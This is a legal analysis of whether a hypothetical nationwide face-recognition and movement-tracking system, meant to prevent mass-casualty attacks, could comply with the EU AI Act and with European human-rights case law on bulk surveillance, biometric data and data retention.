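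RIPOST also allows the software in and around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. The interior minister decides which places qualify. La Quadrature du Net warns that authorisations of three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could make the surveillance almost permanent. The text adopted by the Assemblée nationale makes authorisations for places at permanent risk last as long as the permit for the cameras.

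A designer could copy the French model and analyse what everyone does in certain public places without recording who they are. But this would probably do little to prevent the attacks that worry Bostrom. Someone preparing a biological weapon may do nothing in the street that looks unusual, and the French software struggled even to detect abandoned bags.

A more ambitious system might try to infer from people's faces, gait or gestures that they intend to attack. The Act classes this as emotion recognition, which it defines to include inferring "intentions" from biometric data. It treats such systems as high-risk but does not ban their use in the street. In workplaces and schools, Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A state that wanted to scan laboratory staff for signs of anger would have to rely on the safety exception. Software that detects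 someone opening a freezer without permission would not need the exception, because it does not infer emotions.

### Flagging future killers

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. EU data-protection law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, including their behaviour, location and movements. If the test case flagged people only because of where they had been and whom they had met, it would breach this ban, whether or not the matching was live.

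Having an officer review each alert would not solve the problem, because "solely" describes the basis of the prediction, not who makes the final decision. The Act does allow AI to support a human assessment that is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", so investigators must have those facts before they use AI. For example, if they know that a man has stolen a pathogen, they may use AI to help assess whether a colleague was involved.

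The Act is less clear about whether its ban covers software that combines a profile with a suspicious act, such as an unexplained order for dangerous genetic material. The order is a verifiable fact, but it may be legal. Under Recital 42, the ban does not cover software that assesses the risk of financial fraud from suspicious transactions, so a system that looked for suspicious orders might be exempt by analogy. That exemption probably would not extend to a system that added one trivial fact to everyone's profile, since the ban would then be very easy to avoid.

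The European Commission also says this ban does not cover predictions about locations or legal entities, such as companies. A designer could therefore predict which sites are most likely to be attacked, or screen laboratories and DNA suppliers for poor security. These uses resemble the narrower measures that Bostrom suggests as a start.

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. A state that already holds passport and identity-card photographs can recognise most of its residents without scraping, though many foreign visitors would be missing. The ban could still affect the test case's movement records, because a system that saved a new template of every face its cameras captured would arguably be expanding its database from CCTV footage. A designer could reduce this risk by comparing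 each face with the official photographs, deleting the new template and storing only the name, time and place. Collecting online photographs of one known suspect would be targeted, so the ban would not cover it.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A state might want such a system if it thought mass killers were likely to hold certain extreme beliefs. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering biometric datasets that the state acquired lawfully, and it has another exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The scope of that exception is uncertain, but it can hardly let police infer the religion of every passer-by without making the ban meaningless for them. A designer could still sort people by estimated age or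 height. Police could also consider a manifesto someone had published, because they would learn the person's beliefs from the text and not from their body.

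## What does the European Court of Human Rights require of mass surveillance?

The AI Act may not apply if a government assigns the test case to its intelligence service, but the service must still respect Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on a system that matches everyone's face. Its closest precedent concerns bulk interception, which means collecting large quantities of communications without first choosing a target, and then filtering them. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber set out the conditions under which a state may do this.

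### The British programmes

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents indicating that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, was tapping fibre-optic cables and storing huge volumes of data under the codename TEMPORA. The British government neither confirmed nor denied this, but in 2015 a parliamentary committee described two GCHQ systems. The first compared the traffic on a very small share of "bearers" (the roughly 100,000 channels that make up the global internet) with identifiers of known targets, such as email addresses, and discarded everything that did not match. The second covered even fewer bearers and ran complex queries to find the communications most likely to interest analysts.

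The leaks also revealed two NSA programmes. Under PRISM the agency obtained communications from internet companies, and under Upstream it collected them from the cables of American telecoms firms. GCHQ acknowledged that it had received PRISM material.

Journalists and human-rights groups, including Big Brother Watch and Amnesty International, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. They believed that GCHQ had probably intercepted their messages, but the court mainly examined the law that allowed this. Section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let a minister issue a warrant, without naming anyone in it, to intercept "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands.

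### Safeguards at every stage

The British government argued that the only meaningful interference with private life came when someone selected a message for examination. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It divided bulk interception into four stages and held that Article 8 applies to all of them:

1. The service intercepts communications, along with data about who contacted whom, when and from where, and stores them at least briefly.
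2. Computers apply search terms, known as selectors. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, belongs to a particular person.
3. An analyst examines the selected material.
4. The service keeps the results and uses them, for instance in a report or by sharing them with a foreign agency.

Surveillance becomes more intrusive at each stage. Intercepting data and immediately discarding some of it is not a particularly significant interference. Storing data about someone's private life is always an interference, even if the data are in a code that only a few specialists can interpret. People need the most protection at the end, when an official studies information about a particular person.

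According to a critical commentary, *Not So Grand* (2021), the judges thereby stopped treating access to stored data as a separate interference. Looking up someone's past movements in the test case would then be a later step in a single process. The practical difference may be small, because the judges also required the state to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. Under this principle, which they called "end-to-end safeguards", a body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must also authorise the operation at the outset. The operation must be independently supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

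National law must clearly define eight matters. The judges assessed the British rules on each:

| What the law must define | The judges' view of the British rules |
|---|---|
| 1. The grounds for authorising bulk interception | Broad, which other safeguards could make up for |
| 2. The circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications | Clear enough |
| 3. The procedure for authorisation | Deficient |
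| 4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Adequate, apart from the control of search terms and a vaguely worded ministerial certificate |
| 5. The precautions for sharing material | Adequate |
| 6. The limits on duration and storage, and the rules on deletion | Mostly adequate, but some storage periods were unpublished |
| 7. Supervision by an independent authority | Adequate |
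| 8. Independent review afterwards | Adequate |

The judges assess the system as a whole, so a state does not automatically fail because it is weak on one of these points. In the British case they found three fundamental deficiencies. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms. And analysts could use a search term tied to an identifiable person without prior approval. They recorded their reasons, but an independent commissioner inspected these records only later. Good supervision and a tribunal open to anyone who suspected interception could not make up for these gaps.

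According to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges held unanimously that the bulk interception regime violated Article 8, and that it violated Article 10, on freedom of expression, because it did not sufficiently protect confidential journalistic material. They unanimously found the same two violations in the rules for obtaining data from communications companies. By 12 votes to 5, they found no violation of either article in the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments. The judgment covered only the 2000 Act, which Parliament had by then replaced.

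The judges held that operating a bulk surveillance regime does not in itself violate the Convention. All the objections to the regime before them were about safeguards.

The Grand Chamber decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a complaint by a Swedish legal foundation, on the same day. Sweden's signals-intelligence agency already needed a permit from a special court, the independent authorisation that Britain lacked. Sweden still lost by 15 votes to 2, according to the press release *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and offered no effective review afterwards.

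### The break with earlier rulings

The court had been stricter in some earlier cases. According to a factsheet from the court, in *Klass v. Germany* (1978) it upheld a German law on opening mail and tapping telephones, but held that secret surveillance powers "characterise" a police state and are tolerable only where strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. The law required grounds for suspecting someone and did not permit general, exploratory surveillance.

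In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about mobile-phone tapping, the Grand Chamber required whoever authorises interception to be able to check that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. It criticised Russian courts for authorising the interception of all telephone calls in an area where a crime had occurred.

*Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) concerned a law that let a minister authorise anti-terrorism surveillance of a whole "range of persons". A smaller panel of judges found that the law could affect virtually anyone in Hungary. They held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both to safeguard democratic institutions in general and to obtain vital intelligence in an individual operation. They also required individual suspicion. A year later, in *Mustafa Sezgin Tanrıkulu v. Turkey*, the court criticised a Turkish judge's anti-terrorism order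 that allowed the interception of anyone's communications in the country.

The test case would fail these requirements because it begins without suspicion of anyone. But the court had accepted some bulk interception of international communications in German and British cases of 2006 and 2008, applying six safeguards from its rulings on ordinary wiretapping. The first two required the law to specify which offences could justify interception and which categories of people it could affect. In *Big Brother Watch* the majority found that these two did not readily fit bulk interception and replaced them with the looser "grounds" and "circumstances" in the table. They called reasonable suspicion "less germane" because bulk interception is in principle meant to prevent harm, whereas a wiretap is usually used to investigate a known suspect or crime.

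The majority gave several reasons for treating bulk interception differently:

- **Hidden threats:** International networks of terrorists, criminals and hostile states use technology that helps them avoid detection.
- **Foreign targets:** States often use bulk interception to monitor people abroad, whom they cannot monitor by other means.
- **Different purposes:** States seem to use it mainly for foreign intelligence, counter-terrorism, counter-espionage and the early detection of cyberattacks.
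- **Limited collection:** The service does not monitor a target's phone or computer. It obtains only those of the target's communications that happen to travel over the channels it has tapped.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque of Portugal agreed that the British regime violated the Convention but rejected most of this reasoning, and said the majority had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He considered the argument about suspicion circular. The government said it could not require suspicion because the system was untargeted, but not requiring suspicion was what made it untargeted. He also thought the majority had too little evidence that bulk interception was mainly about foreigners, since the British government had said that analysts might search for data on people in the UK many thousands of times a week. He cited the court's research showing that 23 European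 states prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven practised it, and he thought the majority had confused usefulness with necessity.

Pinto de Albuquerque's criticism of the evidence is strong, particularly because the majority admitted that they had only limited information about how such systems work. His charge of circularity is less decisive, because a state that must suspect someone before it searches cannot use the search to discover plotters it does not already know about. The majority therefore replaced the requirement of suspicion with other safeguards, whereas he would have forbidden the search.

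Three other judges took a middle position in a joint opinion. They accepted bulk collection but wanted a judge to approve every search term tied to an identified person, based on something close to reasonable suspicion. They also warned that criminal investigators might turn from targeted surveillance to bulk data.

*National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026), the most thorough recent criticism, argues that the court has stopped weighing what surveillance achieves against the harm it does, and now only checks whether national law contains the right procedures. Duroy and Scheinin also suspect the judges of a double standard, trusting the governments of Britain and Sweden but examining those of Russia, Turkey and Hungary much more closely. If so, the test case might stand a better chance in some countries than in others.

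### Rulings since 2021

The court has since applied *Big Brother Watch* to people living outside the UK. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), it compared intercepting their messages to searching the home of someone who is abroad, as Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher* reports. It also said that the level of persuasion needed to complain about bulk interception "cannot be unreasonably high", according to Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*. By the same reasoning, a tourist could probably complain about the test case without proving that a particular camera had recorded her.

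The court was more protective of privacy in three rulings from 2024. One of them, *Podchasov v. Russia*, concerned a law that required internet services to store all their users' communications, give the security services direct access to them and help decrypt them. The court held unanimously that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to private life.

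Duroy and Scheinin see this as a possible turning point. If a law destroys the essence of a right, a government could not defend it by pointing to the number of lives at stake. They argue that mass surveillance without individual suspicion can destroy that essence because it takes away people's freedom to choose what they share and with whom. But they acknowledge that the words "without sufficient safeguards" could allow a better-regulated system, and that *Podchasov* may remain an isolated judgment against Russia. The judgment also concerned the content of messages, which the surveillance in the test case does not collect.

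The other two rulings concerned data about communications, such as who called whom and from where. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* the judges found a violation because telecoms companies had to keep such data on all their customers for 14 months. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* they unanimously found that three parts of Polish law violated Article 8: the rules on secret surveillance by the police and intelligence services, a surveillance power under an anti-terrorism law, and a duty on companies to keep everyone's communications data for 12 months in case the authorities later needed them. The judges held that this retention was not limited to what is necessary in a democratic society.

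Three judgments from 2026 extend the demand for safeguards beyond interception:

- **Testing of staff:** In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) the court found a violation because the authorities could order "integrity testing" of certain state employees indiscriminately, using secret intelligence-gathering and without adequate safeguards. A state that wanted to test the staff of its biological laboratories in secret would therefore need clear criteria for choosing whom to test.
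- **Undercover agents:** Bulgarian law allowed the secret services to place agents in organisations and professions. The court unanimously found a violation, as Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, explains. The law set no time limits and provided neither effective oversight nor a remedy, according to ACA-Europe (2026), an association of Europe's highest administrative courts.
- **Secrecy towards individuals:** In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) the court found a violation after the national security agency refused to disclose whether it had gathered data.

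### From cables to cameras

A government defending the test case would rely on *Big Brother Watch* mainly because the judges did not require individual suspicion for bulk interception. Like bulk interception, the test case is meant to discover unknown threats, and mass death is at least as serious as the terrorism, drug trafficking and cyberattacks that the judges had in mind. If the court treated the cameras as another form of bulk surveillance, the lack of individual suspicion would not by itself make them unlawful.

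To rely on the rules for bulk interception, a government would first have to persuade the court that they apply to surveillance inside the country. *Zakharov*, *Szabó* and *Tanrıkulu* all concerned domestic surveillance, and the Grand Chamber did not overrule them. It distinguished bulk interception partly because so much of it is directed abroad, and it described the legitimate purpose as protection against "serious external threats". It added that a state may have less intrusive ways of obtaining the communications of people on its own territory. Police can also search a domestic plotter's house, tap his phone or inspect the laboratory where he works, provided they have some reason to investigate him.

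The judges accepted, however, that GCHQ would inevitably pick up some domestic messages and might sometimes need to search for data on people in the UK. A government could therefore argue that the court has already allowed some bulk surveillance of a country's own population. But these were side effects of a system aimed at communications crossing the border, whereas almost everyone recorded in the test case would be inside the country.

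Filtering also works differently in the test case. GCHQ tapped only the bearers most likely to carry useful foreign communications, and its computers discarded most of the content within days without linking it to anyone. In the test case, the system identifies every passer-by at the start. A stored face template therefore works much like a strong selector, because it singles out one person's data. The court requires the service to justify each strong selector, record the justification and have someone else check it before use. In a country of 80 million people, the service would need 80 million justifications, and for nearly all of them it could give no reason specific to that person.

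The government might reply that no official sees a name until the software raises an alert. This would reduce the intrusion, since the judges consider examination by an analyst more intrusive than automatic processing. But they also held that storage alone is an interference, and that automatic processing makes safeguards more important. Bostrom's option of hiding identities would fit the judgment better than the test case does.

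The test case keeps movement records so that analysts can discover unknown threats by piecing together small items that at first seem unimportant. There is a useful precedent for this. GCHQ kept data about communications for up to several months, even when they matched no search term, and the British government gave the same reason. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this, though it wanted the storage periods published.

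*Pietrzak* and *Škoberne* support the opposite conclusion. They are closer to the test case because they concern data that a state required companies to keep on everyone in the country. In *Big Brother Watch* itself, the judges listed location tracking among the ways bulk data can "paint an intimate picture" of someone. Duroy and Scheinin add that precise location data can show whether a person visited a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a gay bar. Keeping a record for a few weeks might be lawful under the British precedent, but keeping it permanently probably would not be, because the law must limit how long the state stores data.

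The government would also need evidence that the system works. The judges called bulk interception vital to national security partly because Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation had studied secret material and concluded that no alternative could replace it. Duroy and Scheinin question this evidence, arguing that in at least four of the six short success stories the reviewer published, and possibly all six, the agencies used bulk data to follow up an existing suspicion. There is even less evidence that cameras can find unknown mass killers.

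A parliament could still write a law that addresses all eight matters in the table. Whether that would be enough depends on how the court applies its test. Duroy and Scheinin think the French behaviour-detection software might pass if the judges only check procedures, but should fail if they follow *Podchasov*. When Duroy and Scheinin wrote in June 2026, the court had decided one case on face recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia*, and none on software that analyses behaviour on video.

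A much narrower system would have a better chance of meeting the Court's requirements. Suppose an independent body allowed a security service to run cameras for six months around a few airports and high-security laboratories, looking for foreign agents it suspected of trying to obtain a pathogen. The service would justify each name on the watchlist in advance and immediately delete the template of anyone who did not match. This resembles the first British system, which compared traffic on selected bearers with a list of known targets. However, it would miss the person Bostrom worries about most, because that person would not be on any watchlist.

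## How have European judges treated faces, fingerprints and DNA?

The rulings on bulk interception are about messages. The European Court of Human Rights has a separate line of cases on records of people's bodies, which began with fingerprints and DNA and now extends to photographs and live face recognition. These cases are closer to the test case than the interception rulings are, and on the whole they would make it harder to defend.

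### Fingerprints and DNA of people never convicted

In January 2001 British police arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery, and took his fingerprints and a DNA sample. A court later acquitted him. In March police arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both asked the police to destroy their data. The police refused because a new law allowed them to keep it indefinitely.

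In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Grand Chamber held unanimously that keeping the applicants' fingerprints and DNA violated Article 8. The judges called the power "blanket and indiscriminate" because police could keep the data indefinitely, however minor the suspected offence and however young the suspect. Acquitted people had little chance of getting their data removed, and no independent body reviewed refusals.

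As evidence that keeping the data was useful, the British government said that more than 8,000 DNA profiles of people who were never convicted had later matched DNA from crime scenes, including those of over 100 murders. Police would have had to destroy these profiles under the old law. The judges accepted that the database helped to solve crimes, but objected that the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on the data of unconvicted people. They also noted that Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only if prosecutors had charged them with a violent or sexual offence, and normally for only three years.

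The power in *Marper* covered only people the police had arrested. A database of everyone would go further, since most people in it would never have been suspected of anything.

A government could reply that a universal database stigmatises nobody. The judges had worried that S. and Marper, who were entitled to the presumption of innocence, were being treated like convicted criminals, and this concern largely disappears if the police hold everyone's data. But the other objections become stronger, because a universal database has no connection to any offence, makes no exception for children and, in the test case, has no time limit.

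### Convicted people and photographs

The court later applied similar reasoning to people convicted of crimes. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), a man arrested for drink-driving in Northern Ireland had pleaded guilty, paid a £50 fine and lost his licence for a year. The police planned to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The court unanimously found a violation, because the police took no account of how serious the offence was or whether they still needed the data, and he had no real way to have the decision reviewed.

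The photograph matters most for the test case. The judges held that taking and keeping it interfered with his private life, partly because police could run face-recognition software on it. Taking and keeping an ordinary photograph can therefore need more justification once software can search it.

The British government argued that the more data police keep, the more crime they prevent. The judges replied that this argument would justify storing data on the whole population, which would be excessive. They had said much the same in *M.K. v. France* (2013), a case about a man whose fingerprints French police took when they suspected him of stealing books.

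These remarks are the closest the court has come to rejecting a universal police database. But it has not ruled on one, because neither country had built one and both governments were defending measures against ordinary crime. A government that feared millions of deaths would argue that its case was different. It would still have to explain why it needed everyone's data, since a larger benefit does not by itself show that a smaller database would fail.

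### A protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist whose prosecution had caused a public outcry. Police found photographs and a video of this on a public Telegram channel during routine internet monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights recounted Glukhin's claim that they used face recognition twice. He said they first identified him from screenshots and collected footage from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than €300, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

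Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the software. Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account anyway, because nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly and the Russian government had not explicitly denied it. This reasoning could help people challenge the test case, whose operators would probably want to keep much of it secret.

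In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found violations of both private life and freedom of expression. It strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, since police could process biometric data for almost any purpose connected with the administration of justice. But it based its finding on necessity. Glukhin had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody, so using technology as intrusive as face recognition against him met no "pressing social need". The judges also warned that using it on peaceful protesters may deter others from protesting.

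The judgment also sets a general standard for police use of face recognition. It requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and the need for safeguards is greater when the recognition is live. The judges asked for a high level of justification for any face recognition and "the highest level of justification" for live use.

They did not say what would meet that standard. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that the court considers the technology highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights as such. Three questions important to the test case remain open:

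- **Threats to life:** The judges did not have to decide whether police may use live recognition to stop a killing, let alone a mass killing.
- **Other passengers:** Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition by September 2017, according to the facts set out in the judgment. To find Glukhin, such cameras would have had to scan many other people, but the court ruled only on how the police had treated him.
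- **Unknown suspects:** The police were looking for a particular man. The court has not considered software that searches a crowd for someone who might commit a crime in future.

Preventing mass death would be a far better reason for live recognition than enforcing the rules on demonstrations. A request to find a named man with a stolen pathogen might well meet the highest standard. The aim in the test case is equally serious, but the government could not show that scanning any particular person, or even any particular city, would help achieve it.

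### The British rulings on live face recognition

British judges have examined live scanning in more detail than the Strasbourg court has. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires UK public authorities to respect Convention rights, so people can rely on Article 8 in national courts.

The first case was *Bridges*. South Wales Police had scanned crowds in Cardiff, and Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, objected that their cameras had probably captured his face. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the scanning was not "in accordance with the law" because the rules left individual officers too much discretion. Police could put someone on a watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence about that person, and they had no criteria for choosing where to place the cameras. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) summarises these two problems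 as the "who question" and the "where question".

The Court of Appeal nevertheless rejected Bridges' argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It considered the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist negligible. It said the number of people affected did not give that effect more weight, because assessing proportionality requires judgment rather than multiplication.

A government defending the test case could use this to describe each scan as a trivial intrusion and refuse to add up 80 million of them. But Bostrom's argument from expected harm also relies on multiplication, and it would be inconsistent to count every potential victim while ignoring how many people the cameras watch. Under the London police's own policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people.

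The second case concerned that policy, which the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

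The policy allows live recognition in only three situations:

1. At hotspots for crime or missing persons.
2. To protect critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence indicates a likely threat to public safety.
3. Where specific intelligence indicates that someone eligible for a watchlist is likely to be present.

To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area. The claimants argued that these rules barely limited the police. Their expert calculated that the rules would allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, and later gave a figure of 62%.

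Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They refused to admit the expert's reports because the question was whether clear rules prevented arbitrary decisions, not how much of London they covered. They found that the rules on why, whom and where to scan, taken together, sufficiently limited officers' discretion. The claimants intended to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026).

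The ruling is narrow. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this limited challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, or linking face recognition to the city's ordinary CCTV, because they thought this would be speculation.

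Under the two British cases, a law in the test case ordering the police to scan everyone, everywhere, all the time might avoid the objection that defeated South Wales Police, because it would leave officers no discretion about whom to scan or where. Holgate and Farbey quote an earlier Supreme Court judgment, under which a rule requiring officials to act in every case may be certain enough to count as law but may still be unnecessary or disproportionate. The government would also need clear rules on what makes the software flag someone, because a vague description of suspicious behaviour would restore officers' discretion.

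### Why deletion matters so much

The British courts could call the effect on passers-by negligible largely because the software immediately deletes the template of any face that does not match. Deletion happens "within micro-seconds", according to The Data Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a note by barristers. The London system also blurs the unmatched person's face on the operator's screen. The Court of Appeal called automatic deletion "crucial" and said that police policies should require it.

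In *Bridges* the judges held that Article 8 applies even if the software holds someone's biometric data for only a moment, so deletion does not remove the interference altogether. But deletion does mean that no officer learns who walked past and nobody can search the data later. The London force also deletes its watchlists within 24 hours. It generally keeps the camera footage for up to 31 days, so it can still look at recordings of people whose templates it has deleted.

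In the test case, by contrast, the database contains everyone, so in principle every face matches and there are no non-matches to delete. The system then adds each match to a record of that person's movements. A court could not call this negligible for the reasons given in *Bridges*. The resulting database would be closer to the one in *Marper*, and worse in one respect, because a fingerprint on file mainly helps police to identify someone, whereas a movement record also reveals what the person does.

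Permanent records would also preserve mistakes. Thompson cleared up his misidentification by showing officers a photograph of his passport on his phone. In the test case, the system could add Thompson's journey to his brother's record without either man knowing.

In tests, the London software made such mistakes more often when it searched a larger database. Holgate and Farbey cite results from the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute. At a threshold the force has since made stricter, the software wrongly matched one face in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

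A system with a short watchlist and immediate deletion would largely avoid these problems, but it could not reconstruct the earlier movements of someone who later came under suspicion.

### Live scanning in 2025 and 2026

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces, received 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests, according to the force's annual report. That is about one arrest for every 3,300 faces. The technology is also moving from vans to fixed positions. Police made 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is a slightly higher rate, about one for every 2,700 faces.

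The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that overall crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because it might have fallen without them.

The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of scanning vans in England and Wales. In London, police plan to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). A legal challenge to those cameras would raise one of the questions that Holgate and Farbey dismissed as speculative.

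Civil-liberties groups oppose the expansion. In August 2026 several of them asked Nottinghamshire Police to stop its planned scanning, arguing that the technology treats everyone as a suspect by default (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). British judges have so far given more weight to what the police do with the data, though the groups' argument may fairly describe how people experience the cameras.

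No statute deals specifically with police face recognition in England and Wales. Police rely on their general common-law powers, data-protection law and policies they write themselves. In November 2026 the government announced that it would change this, after a public consultation. The planned law would let police use face recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, and when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction against forces that break the rules.

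The proposed condition about wanted people goes further than the courts have required. Bridges asked for a similar but stricter condition, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be present, but the judges did not consider it necessary. If Parliament adopts the government's version, police could not lawfully run the test case, because it does not start with wanted people. The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

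The framework may also make new forms of surveillance easier to introduce. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework will give specific powers to police and other public bodies and support the adoption of emerging surveillance technologies. Parliament could later pass a law that expressly permits the test case. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament and can only declare it incompatible with the Convention, which leaves it in force. The people affected could then complain to Strasbourg.

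### Cameras inside a laboratory

A state might instead watch the few places where someone could obtain or make a biological weapon. The main Strasbourg precedent on cameras at work is *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona had noticed large stock losses. He installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones at the tills, but told the staff only about the visible ones. The cameras recorded employees helping to steal goods, and the company dismissed 14 people.

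The Grand Chamber held, by 14 votes to 3, that the Spanish courts had not violated Article 8 by accepting the footage. The filming had lasted ten days, covered only the area around the tills, and followed a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct. The judges warned that the slightest suspicion would not justify hidden cameras. They also said that employees can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and changing rooms, quite a lot in a closed office, and much less where colleagues or customers can see them.

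A high-security laboratory could probably film its benches and freezers openly, because staff would know about the cameras and the danger of theft or misuse is obvious. Filming changing rooms would be harder to justify, even though a thief might well hide a vial there, so searching bags at the exit might be legally safer. Hidden cameras would need a specific reason, such as a missing sample.

*López Ribalda* gives less support for permanent filming, and it also concerned a private employer and ordinary video. If the state ran the laboratory and matched every face, a court would probably apply the stricter standard from *Glukhin*. The government could still make a much better case for this than for cameras in every street, because it would be watching a small number of people who had chosen to work with dangerous pathogens.

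## When does EU law let a state collect data on everyone?

The EU's Court of Justice more often asks whether the state may collect the data at all, while the Strasbourg court, in its rulings on bulk interception, mainly asked whether national law had enough safeguards. The Court of Justice has also ranked the aims that can justify collecting data on everyone. Its main rulings concern phone records, airline bookings and police fingerprint files, so applying them to cameras requires some argument by analogy.

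### The Charter test

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter sets the conditions for limiting the rights to private life (Article 7) and data protection (Article 8). A limit must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, be proportionate, and serve either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people.

The Court of Justice explained in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its ruling on airline passenger data, that a state interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection as soon as it obtains someone's data, even if the data are not sensitive and the person suffers no inconvenience. The interference must be strictly necessary, and the law must contain clear and precise rules, especially if computers analyse the data. Objective criteria must also connect the data with the state's aim. Mass surveillance often fails this requirement because most of the people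 it covers have nothing to do with the threat.

The main ruling on the essence of private life is *Schrems* (2015). Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, objected to Facebook sending his data from Ireland to the United States because he feared that intelligence agencies there could read them. The judges struck down the European Commission decision that allowed such transfers. They held that a law compromises the essence of private life if it gives the authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2015, *Weber, DRI and Schrems*). They also held that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of another Charter right, effective judicial protection.

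The test case does not record what people say, so a government would argue that it leaves the essence of private life intact. *Ligue des droits humains* partly supports this argument, but the judges' reasons apply poorly to the test case. They reasoned that passenger data mainly reveal someone's air travel and cannot by themselves give a "full overview" of that person's private life. They also relied on the fact that the law banned the processing of sensitive data and limited what the authorities could use other data for. A permanent record of everywhere a person goes comes much closer to a full overview, and biometric data used to identify someone are sensitive data under EU law.

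Still, the Court of Justice has not found that retaining phone location data destroys the essence of the right to privacy, although these data can also reveal a great deal. The surveillance in the test case would be more likely to fail because it is not strictly necessary.

### Phone records and the ranking of aims

A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to keep data on all their customers for between six months and two years. They had to keep traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when, and location data, but not the content of messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid, partly because it covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to serious crime.

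Several countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige AB v Post- och telestyrelsen* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British rules, the judges held that states may not order companies to keep everyone's data to fight crime, even serious crime. States may order companies to keep data on particular groups or places if objective evidence links these to serious crime.

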